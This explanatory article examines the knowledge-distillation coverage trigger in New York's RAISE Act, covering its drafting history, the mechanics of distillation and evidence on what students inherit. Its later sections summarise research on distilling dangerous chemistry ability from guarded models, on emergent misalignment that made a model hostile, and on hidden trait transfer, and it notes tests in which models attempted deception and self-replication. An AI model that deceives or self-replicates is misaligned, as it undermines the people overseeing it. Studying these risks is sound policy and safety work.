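# Knowledge distillation as a coverage trigger in New York's RAISE Act

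## The original law and the training method it named

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its first version on 19 December 2025. That version applied to "frontier models". A model qualified if its developer had trained it with an enormous amount of computation, at a cost above $100 million. A model also qualified if its developer had made it by knowledge distillation, in which one model (the teacher) supplies the answers or predictions that a second, usually smaller model (the student) trains on. The student's own training had to cost more than $5 million.

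The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Before deploying a frontier model, a "large developer" had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, keep records of its safety tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to review the protocol every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney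 general could seek civil penalties in court of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the act gave private citizens no right to sue.

### The two-part definition

Paragraph (a) of the definition covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The act defined compute cost as the cost of the computing used in the final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training began.

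Paragraph (b), the distillation trigger, covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model as defined in paragraph (a)" if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. It set no minimum number of operations for the student, and its cost threshold was one-twentieth of the one in paragraph (a). Coverage therefore depended on the size of the teacher and on a compute cost for the student that was large by ordinary standards but small for the leading laboratories. The act defined knowledge distillation more narrowly than engineers do.

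A lawyer working through the trigger would have asked four questions, in this order:

1. Did the developer make the model by knowledge distillation, and did the teacher meet paragraph (a)?
2. Did the student's compute cost exceed $5 million?
3. Had the developer trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models?
4. Did anyone develop, deploy or operate the model, wholly or partly, in New York State?

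The teacher model and the cost of distillation determine whether the student is a frontier model. The developer's total spending determines whether anyone owes duties for it, and the link to New York determines whether the state's law applies. Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model that meets paragraph (a), distils it into a student for $8 million, and sells access to the student in Albany. Every condition is met. If any condition failed, the trigger would have no practical effect on the student, although a model not made by distillation could still qualify under paragraph (a) if it was large enough.

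The second route was easy to miss. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, written after the bill passed the legislature, described it as covering any model that cost at least $100 million in compute. That fairly describes the developers the act was meant to reach, but it leaves out that an $8 million model could also be a frontier model.

### From introduction to signature

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. The Assembly version, A6453, was introduced on 5 March 2025, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The Senate version, S6953, was introduced on 27 March. Each amended version of a New York bill gets a new lettered print. Open States' *S 6953*, a log of the bill's progress, lists print A on 3 June and print B on 9 June. The Senate passed print B on 12 June, and the Assembly substituted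 it for its own A6453-B and passed it the same day.

Nearly six months passed before the legislature delivered the bill to Governor Hochul on 9 December. The Center for AI Safety had explained that lawmakers could send it at any point in 2025, and that she would then have up to 30 days to sign it, veto it or negotiate a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the one she signs. Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted.

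Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that most of it would change. She had proposed replacing all of it with the wording of a weaker California law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators bargained some stronger measures back in, and the two sides agreed on a rewrite based on the California law. That day's announcements are therefore confusing to compare with the text she signed. The sponsors' statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists a new office in the Department of Financial Services and fines of $3 million for repeat violations, both of which come from the agreed rewrite. The signed text doesn't create the office, and it sets a maximum fine of $30 million for repeat violations.

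The governor signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It dropped the distillation clause, so the definition in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) depends on the amount of computation used in training.

### How distillation works

The method is simplest to see in a model that sorts photographs. For each photograph the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every category it knows. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

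qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for category i, exp is the exponential function, and the denominator adds up the same quantity over all the categories. T is the temperature, which is normally set to 1, where it has no effect. A higher T shrinks the gaps between the scores before the exponential magnifies them, which makes the probabilities more even.

Given a photograph of a BMW, a teacher that knows three categories might score BMW at 4 and the other two at 2 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probability of BMW is 54.6 / 63.0, or about 0.87. At T = 2, the scores are halved to 2, 1 and 0, and their exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of BMW falls to 7.4 / 11.1, or about 0.67.

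| Category | Teacher's score | Correct label | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

(The T = 1 column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The ranking is the same at both temperatures, but the wrong answers get more of the probability at the higher one. The correct label, which a human annotator could supply, shows only that "garbage truck" and "carrot" are both wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

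The categories come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the Google paper that named the method. They argued that a model's knowledge lies in how it maps inputs to outputs, and that the relative sizes of its small probabilities reveal much of that mapping. They raised the temperature because a good teacher model usually assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. This reflects a real difference between the two shapes, but probabilities that small barely affect a student model's training until a higher temperature enlarges them.

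Training then goes as follows. The developer picks a set of examples, which may be the teacher's original training data or fresh material with no labels at all. The teacher processes each example at a raised temperature, and the resulting probabilities, called soft targets, become the answers the student has to match. The student processes the same example at the same temperature. A loss function measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

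loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is at its lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. After each batch of examples the training program nudges the student's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. Once training ends, the student goes back to a temperature of 1 for ordinary use.

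In the BMW example, an untrained student that gives all three categories the same score assigns each a probability of 0.33. Its loss against the teacher's targets at T = 2 is 1.10; the lowest possible loss, which it would reach by copying the teacher exactly, is 0.83. Training adjusts each of the student's scores in proportion to the difference between its probability and the teacher's. It therefore raises the score for BMW, lowers the one for garbage truck a little (0.33 against 0.24) and lowers the one for carrot nearly three times as much (0.33 against 0.09). With the bare label as the target, training would lower the scores for garbage truck and carrot by the same amount, so the student would learn nothing from the photograph about how trucks relate to cars.

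Hinton and his co-authors found that it helped to use the correct labels as well, where these were available. The student's loss is then a weighted average of its cross-entropy with the teacher's soft targets at the raised temperature and its cross-entropy with the correct label at T = 1. They generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the label part. The gradients from the soft targets shrink in proportion to 1/T², so the developer multiplies that part of the loss by T² (by four, at T = 2) to keep the balance between the two parts steady when the temperature changes.

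### What the 2015 experiments found

Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed in 2006, before the technique was called distillation, that a single small model could learn what a large group of models had learned. They trained the small model to match the group's raw scores, and Hinton and colleagues later proved that this amounts to distillation at a very high temperature. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton and colleagues with introducing "knowledge distillation" as a technical term, but also extends it to any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. The term had both a strict and a loose sense within its first year, which matters for a statute whose coverage can depend on it.

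Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary small network had none of the usual protections against memorising its training data, and those alone might have reduced its errors. For a variation that gives stronger evidence, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because it had learned to treat 3 as a very unlikely answer. With that bias corrected, it got only 14 wrong. It had learned to recognise 3s without seeing one, from the probabilities the large network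 gave to 3 when shown other digits.

A speech recognition experiment tested the method more fairly, at closer to commercial scale. The baseline was a slightly dated version of the model behind Android's voice search, trained on about 2,000 hours of English. It classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly. Combining the predictions of ten such models raised accuracy to 61.1%, and a single student distilled from the ten reached 60.8% with a tenth of the computation needed to run them. The researchers then trained the baseline model on only 3% of the data. Its accuracy was 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets from a model trained on all the data.

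That last result comes closest to explaining why a student can be so cheap to train. The teacher's developer has already paid to find the patterns in the full body of data, and the soft targets pass on much of what it found through a small number of examples. But these models classified digits and sounds, and the students were trained with the teacher's full list of probabilities. A law on frontier models would mostly deal with students that are language models, many of which learn differently.

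### Students that learn from text alone

A language model is also a kind of classifier. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and selects one. A developer with full access to the teacher can therefore distil it token by token, as described above. An outsider who pays for access to someone else's model usually cannot, because they receive the finished text without the probabilities behind it.

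In the common variant, the developer writes many prompts, collects the teacher's text answers, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to produce the rest. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this as generating synthetic training data. She noted that it differs somewhat from what the Google researchers had developed for images and speech.

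In the BMW example, the student now sees only the answer "BMW", not the soft targets. Repeating the question can recover some of the information they carried. If the teacher answers it a hundred times at T = 1, it will give the answer "garbage truck" about twelve times. Longer answers recover more. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and those steps show a student how to reach a solution as well as what the solution is. In Mint's *Here's why AI model distillation has gained spotlight in AI race* (2026), Florian Tramèr, who researches machine-learning security at ETH Zurich, compared this to a book of hard mathematics problems, from which readers learn far more if it prints worked solutions instead of only the final answers.

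Distillation can use a small amount of text. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company records, which The Straits Times published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Qwen2.5-72B was already a capable model, so the examples refined abilities that Alibaba had paid to build.

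### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Distillation is most routine inside the large AI companies, which distil their biggest models into smaller ones that answer faster and cost less to run. Toner gave Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. The same company owns the teacher and the student, so it has access to every probability the teacher outputs. Academic researchers also train small models on the output of commercial ones, which the companies largely accept as long as the small models do not compete with their products.

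Companies also use distillation to train models that compete with the original, and this use is disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. In early 2026 both companies, along with Google, published accounts of what they called distillation attacks by Chinese firms. Anthropic's account, the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By November, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times, distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the training material. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard development technique.

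How much of a teacher's ability the student gains is less clear than either side tends to suggest. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, whose view was closer to theirs, told senators in April that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training, chiefly creating training data, but that nobody can use it to copy a whole model, and that the public evidence does not show how large the boost is.

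## Why the bill covered small models

Paragraph (a) of the definition measured what a developer put into a model. Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so regulators can use such a threshold to identify the strongest ones without testing them.

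Distillation weakens the link between training compute and capability. Suppose a student model with 32 billion parameters is trained twice on 800,000 of a teacher model's answers, each 5,000 tokens long. That is 8 billion tokens of training, which takes about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/65,000 of the threshold. If the student ends up nearly as capable as its teacher, it could help someone build the same weapon, but a law based only on operations would cover the teacher and exempt the student.

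A count of operations also leaves out the work saved when a teacher model writes training data. According to Toner, writing that data is a major part of advanced AI development.

The argument for the distillation trigger therefore depends on whether student models acquire enough of their teachers' abilities, particularly the dangerous ones, to need the same rules.

### What the sponsor said

Alex Bores explained the clause in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview with Nathan Labenz from when the bill still required independent audits. He said it was "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. Developers were training new models on larger ones, he said, and the new models brought their own risks. He did not want the law to bind only the first companies to reach a given level of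 ability while later ones, especially overseas, were free to introduce similar risks.

Labenz expected the clause to be among the most disputed in the bill and asked what would be lost if the legislature deleted it. Bores answered that the act would then apply only to individual models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and would not cover anything like DeepSeek. He agreed with Labenz's summary that the clause was for companies that work at large scale but use distillation, so that even their largest models fall below the main definition's thresholds while having capabilities similar to those of models that meet them.

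Bores acknowledged that the clause would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, the model that prompted it. He said V3 had trained on OpenAI's o1, which had used fewer than 10^26 operations, so V3 had no qualifying teacher. He offered no evidence in the interview for either claim. He also said "parameters" several times where the bill counts operations, and a threshold of 10^26 parameters would be far beyond any existing model. His legal point still holds, because paragraph (b) did not cover a student whose teacher was below the threshold, however good the student was. He had in mind a future model like V3 with a bigger teacher.

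That future DeepSeek would also have needed a large training budget to be covered. Bores stressed that the act did not apply to anyone who had spent less than $100 million on training frontier models, and he mentioned 20 distillations at $5 million each as one way to reach that total. A newcomer that had trained only a single $6 million student model would have had no obligations under the act. The clause was narrower than its stated inspiration suggests. It could cover a well-funded follower, or the smaller models of a company that had already trained a very large one, but not a small team that unexpectedly built a strong model.

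A second reason appears in a published summary of Odd Lots' *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop* (2025), a podcast episode with Bores released the day before the governor signed the bill. The summary says China uses distillation to get around export controls on computing power, but it does not quote Bores on this, so the claim may be a paraphrase. The reasoning is probably that the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a company short of chips will struggle to carry out a run of 10^26 operations. Distillation needs far fewer chips, so a threshold based only on operations would tend to exempt the developers whom the export controls constrain.

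The trigger attached safety duties to distilled models that had some connection with New York, but it would not have stopped anyone from distilling an American model. Bores told Labenz that availability in the state through an app store would be enough. According to the Odd Lots summary, a foreign developer that ignored the law risked an injunction keeping its product out of US app stores. That threat matters much less to a company that posts its model's weights online for anyone to download than to one that wants American customers.

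The order of events fits Bores's account. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, he said he sent major developers a first draft in August 2024 and a second in December, before publishing the bill in March 2025. If DeepSeek's sudden fame in January prompted the clause, the clause probably entered the bill after the second draft.

### Where the five million dollars came from

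Bores did not explain the $5 million floor in either interview. It is just below the cost of about $6 million that Labenz recalled DeepSeek reporting for V3. That may be deliberate, or $5 million may simply have been a round number.

Sponsors of a New York bill explain their reasons for it in an accompanying memorandum. *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists the concerns in the RAISE Act's memorandum: tests in which models attempted deception and self-replication, growing risks of models helping with biological weapons, warnings from AI companies about approaching danger levels, and the industry's expectation that federal rules would not arrive in time. The list does not include distillation or the $5 million figure, but the summary may have left them out, so this is only weak evidence that the memorandum did not mention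 them.

The drafting history is more informative, because the $5 million figure moved. In the March 2025 print published by the New York State Senate, paragraph (b) had no cost floor, so any student of a paragraph (a) model was a frontier model. The figure was in the definition of "large developer", which required a person to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and to have spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. Print A, also from the New York State Senate, kept this arrangement. Print B moved the figure into paragraph (b), where it stayed in the signed text.

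The move made a large difference to companies that owned a big teacher. Suppose a company had spent $150 million on a paragraph (a) model and then distilled a student for $50,000. Under the first two versions, the teacher made the company a large developer, and the student was a frontier model whatever it cost. The company would have needed a safety protocol, test records and safeguards before releasing the student. Print B exempted the student and stopped cheap students from counting towards the $100 million total.

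It partly answered an objection from the AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open AI development. The group argued that an open-source developer covered by the act would have to assess and reduce every potential risk from any smaller model distilled from its own, and called this impossible. The developer of a downloadable model cannot know who is distilling it or why.

The bill required less than the objection implies. Under print A, the developer had to describe how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This meant testing the teacher, not inspecting each student that strangers made. But while paragraph (b) had no cost floor, "another frontier model" included every student, even one that a hobbyist had distilled over a weekend. After print B, it covered only new paragraph (a) models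 and distilled students costing more than $5 million, which greatly reduced the worry about unknown users but did not eliminate it.

Bores told Tech Brew that developers sent him comments on each draft, and the legislature amended the bill twice before passing it. One of those comments may well have led to the change, but he did not say so.

### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek published the best-known evidence for the sponsors' premise on 20 January 2025, about two months before the Senate version of the bill appeared. It released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on R1's output. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1 to put together about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then trained existing models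 from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family to reproduce the answers. This was the text-only variant of distillation, and DeepSeek did not follow it with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for right answers).

The paper reports these scores, as percentages:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
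| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of its teacher's score in mathematics and 87% in programming, with about a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student did much worse, and its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

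DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size, 32 billion parameters, with no teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the one distilled from R1. This comparison best supports Bores's argument because the two models had a similar starting point.

As in the Shanghai Jiao Tong project, however, distillation refined a model that Alibaba had already used a lot of computation to train. Alibaba had trained the 32-billion-parameter starting model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. R1's own starting model, V3, used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The student's starting model had therefore taken about as much computation as the teacher's.

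By the same arithmetic, R1's training compute was about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold, so none of its six student models would have been a frontier model under the signed text, regardless of what they cost.

### How far the gains extend

Later work made distillation's cost advantage clearer. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time and brought the model to 67.6% on the AIME 2024 math exam. Distillation, in which the student wrote answers and a larger Qwen model supplied its probabilities for each token, took 1,800 hours, about a tenth as much, and reached 74.4%. That figure excludes the training of the larger model, but a company's cost of distilling from an existing model would exclude it too.

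Distillation can also work with very little teaching material. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. The Gemini teacher solved 18. With only 30 problems, the difference between 17 and 18 means little, but the rise from 8 is too large to be luck. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the most likely explanation is that the Qwen model already contained most of the knowledge it needed and learned from Gemini how to use it.

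All of these scores are for the kinds of problem that the students were trained on. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, is the standard warning against reading too much into such results. The researchers trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and more careful tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

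Those students had weak starting models and learned from short answers with little reasoning, so the finding does not directly apply to the students of 2025. Some of DeepSeek's results suggest the opposite. The LiveCodeBench problems in its paper dated from August 2024 onwards, so most were too recent to have been in the Qwen models' training data. The 32-billion-parameter student still kept most of R1's ability on them, although they were of a familiar type.

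Evidence on unfamiliar types of task is less favourable. Huan, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry the improvement into other fields. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other fields too, while those trained to imitate written answers, as in text-only distillation, often lost some general ability. A developer who wanted a broadly capable student would therefore need broad teaching material, which costs more to collect.

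*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), by Li, Yue, Xu and colleagues, reports that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from a strong teacher's long chains of reasoning. They often learned more from shorter, simpler explanations or from a weaker teacher. This is consistent with the poor results of DeepSeek's smallest model, and it gives some support to a cost floor, since students that small are usually cheap to train.

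Most of the experiments concern students that cost far less than $5 million to distil, which the signed text exempted. They show that a little distillation can transfer considerable skill in mathematics and programming, but they provide little evidence about the multimillion-dollar students that the text did cover. For those, a regulator would have had to rely mostly on what the large companies chose to publish about their own smaller models.

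### Dangerous knowledge and refusals

The act concerned weapons and crimes committed by AI systems, so a student model's score in a mathematics competition is only indirect evidence. It matters more whether the student acquires abilities that could cause critical harm, and whether it also acquires the teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), by Kaunismaa, Griffin, Hughes and colleagues, tests the first directly by measuring whether a well-guarded teacher can make an unguarded student more dangerous. The researchers asked leading models harmless questions in fields close to hazardous chemistry, which the models answered without objection, and trained freely available models on the answers. The students closed about 40% of the gap between their original performance and that of an unrestricted leading model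 on tests of making and processing dangerous chemicals. More capable teachers and larger sets of answers produced more dangerous students.

This is the strongest evidence for tying a student's coverage to its teacher, because the danger grew with the teacher's ability. It also suggests that refusals don't protect a teacher from this use, since the researchers never had to ask it for anything dangerous. But 40% is well short of a copy, and making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a written chemistry test doesn't measure. The students in an experiment like this would also very probably fall below a $5 million floor, so the clause would not have covered them.

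The results on refusals are mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students wrote less toxic text than the models they had started from, which suggests that a student can learn some of a teacher's safe behavior along with its style. But *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by Zhou, Liu, Zhao and colleagues, found that a student distilled from DeepSeek's R1 was less safe than the Llama model it had started from, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. R1 itself answered such requests fairly often. The student may have learned to do so from R1, or further training of any kind may have weakened Meta's refusal training, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

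Labenz described an extreme case of the second possibility to Bores. Researchers on a project to which he had made a small contribution trained an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model became hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with code and expressed admiration for Hitler, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Labenz said the training cost about $25. He told the story to show how much freedom the bill left people with small budgets, but it also shows that the cost of a training run is a poor guide to how much the run changes a model's behaviour.

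Traits can even pass through data that looks meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, but the effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting models. It is therefore mainly a concern for companies that distil their own models, because their teacher and student often share a starting point. Such a company could screen the training data carefully and still pass on a fault it had not noticed in the teacher.

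### Whether testing the teacher is enough

When a developer has tested a teacher model for certain dangers and found none, testing its student for the same dangers would add little. Suppose the company with the $150 million teacher and the $8 million student has tested the teacher with all safeguards removed and found that it gives no real help with weapons. The student is then very unlikely to give any, since students do somewhat worse than their teachers in most published comparisons.

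The argument fails if the teacher turns out to be dangerous. The company would then be relying on trained refusals, filters and access controls to make the teacher fit for release, and none of these passes reliably to a student. The student might refuse less, and the company might run it without the same filters or publish its weights, after which the company could not recall it. The student would then need its own tests, even if it is weaker than the teacher.

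The signed text allowed for some of this difference. The copy in AGORA required a large developer to have "a written safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model, but did not clearly require a separate protocol for each model. A company could plausibly have written one protocol for a teacher and its students, with lighter testing for the students where the teacher's results justified it. The duty to put safeguards in place and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment would still have applied to each model.

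A company that distilled someone else's teacher would have had much less information to work from. The signed text did not require the teacher's developer to publish its test results, so the company could have read how the developer planned to test for dangerous abilities without learning what the tests found.

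## Checking that the training was distillation from a frontier model

A lawyer applying the distillation trigger had to start with how the developer trained the student model. Engineers use the word "distillation" loosely, but the signed text defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or the output of one, "to train a smaller artificial intelligence model with similar or equivalent capabilities". The New York State Senate's copy and the Assembly print in AGORA's database have the same wording. The legislature replaced the definition a little over three months after the governor signed it, so courts had almost no chance to interpret it, and nearly every phrase is open to argument.

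### "Any supervised learning technique"

In supervised learning, the developer gives a model examples with answers and adjusts it until it reproduces those answers. Whether a distillation method counts as supervised learning depends on what the teacher contributes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists three possibilities: the teacher can write an answer, judge the student's answer, or give probabilities for the next token of the student's answer.

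Training on answers that the teacher wrote fits the phrase easily. The soft targets of the 2015 method fit too, because the student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities. The reference to a model's output covers a developer who bought text through a paid service and never had access to the teacher itself. The training files, with a record of which model wrote them, would prove that the training was distillation.

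Reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge probably does not fit the act's definition of knowledge distillation. The student writes several answers to a prompt, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The teacher never gives the student a better answer. Engineers treat supervised learning and reinforcement learning as different families of methods, and the act named only supervised learning.

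DeepSeek's training of R1 shows how supervised and reinforcement learning can mix. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs on which V3 had a clear preference. It trained a reward model on those preferences, then used it to score R1's answers for helpfulness. Neither step alone meets the Act's definition of knowledge distillation. The reward model learned from V3 by supervised learning, but it only produces scores, so it hardly has V3's capabilities. R1 has the capabilities, but it learned from the scores by reinforcement learning.

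A developer could use this gap deliberately. Song and Zheng describe methods for developers who can obtain only a teacher's text. In some, a second model learns to score the student's answers against the teacher's. In another, the differences between the two sets of answers are used to write a marking scheme. The student then trains on the resulting scores. Like ordinary distillation, these methods depend on the teacher's text, but they probably fell outside the act.

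### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is harder to classify. Developers use it because a student trained only on the teacher's finished solutions has no examples of how to continue after its own mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning research in which the worst-case total error from such mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple that error.

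In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer. At each token, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token given the student's text so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Alibaba trained its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student this way.

The most thorough version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. That is the 2015 method applied to text that the student wrote, and it fits "supervised learning" well. The cheapest version uses only the teacher's probability for the token that the student chose. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the most common version in earlier work. It produces a single number for each token:

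signal = log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for the chosen token and q is the student's. Take the untrained student from the BMW example, which gives each of the three categories a probability of 0.33. If it happens to answer "BMW", to which the teacher gives 0.67 at a temperature of 2, the signal is about +0.7 and training makes that answer more likely. If it answers "carrot", to which the teacher gives 0.09, the signal is about −1.3 and training makes that answer less likely. In the second case the student learns that "carrot" was a poor choice, but the signal does not identify the answer that the teacher preferred.

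A developer could argue that this number is a reward and the method is therefore reinforcement learning. A regulator could answer that the student is still learning to match the teacher's predictions, as it does with soft targets. The regulator's argument seems slightly stronger. It would be odd for coverage to depend on how many probabilities the teacher returned, though the definition doesn't resolve the question. In many cases the question wouldn't matter, because developers often combine methods, and a substantial earlier stage of training on teacher-written answers would satisfy the phrase by itself.

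### "Smaller"

The definition requires a larger teacher and a smaller student but doesn't specify how to measure size. There are at least three possible measures: the total number of parameters, the number used for each token, and the amount of computation spent on training. These measures often conflict because many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides parameters into many groups and uses only a few groups for each token.

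The table compares DeepSeek's R1 with one of its students, and two of Meta's Llama 4 models with each other. The Llama 4 parameter counts come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The operation counts come from the rule of thumb, using Llama 4 token counts from Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 4* (2025).

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
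| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen student of R1 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 4.1 × 10^24 |

The Qwen student is far smaller than its teacher by total parameters but slightly larger by training operations, if the count includes Alibaba's training of the starting model. The Llama student of R1 uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, nearly twice as many as R1 uses. If Meta had used Maverick to teach Scout, Scout would have been smaller than Maverick in total parameters, equal in parameters used per token, and larger in training operations.

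Sometimes the teacher and student are the same size on almost any measure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from one of its R1 models, and calls the step knowledge distillation. V3 and the published R1 have the same number of parameters because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains. If the R1 model used as the teacher was the same size as the published one, V3 was not smaller than its teacher, so the step would not have been knowledge distillation under New York's definition.

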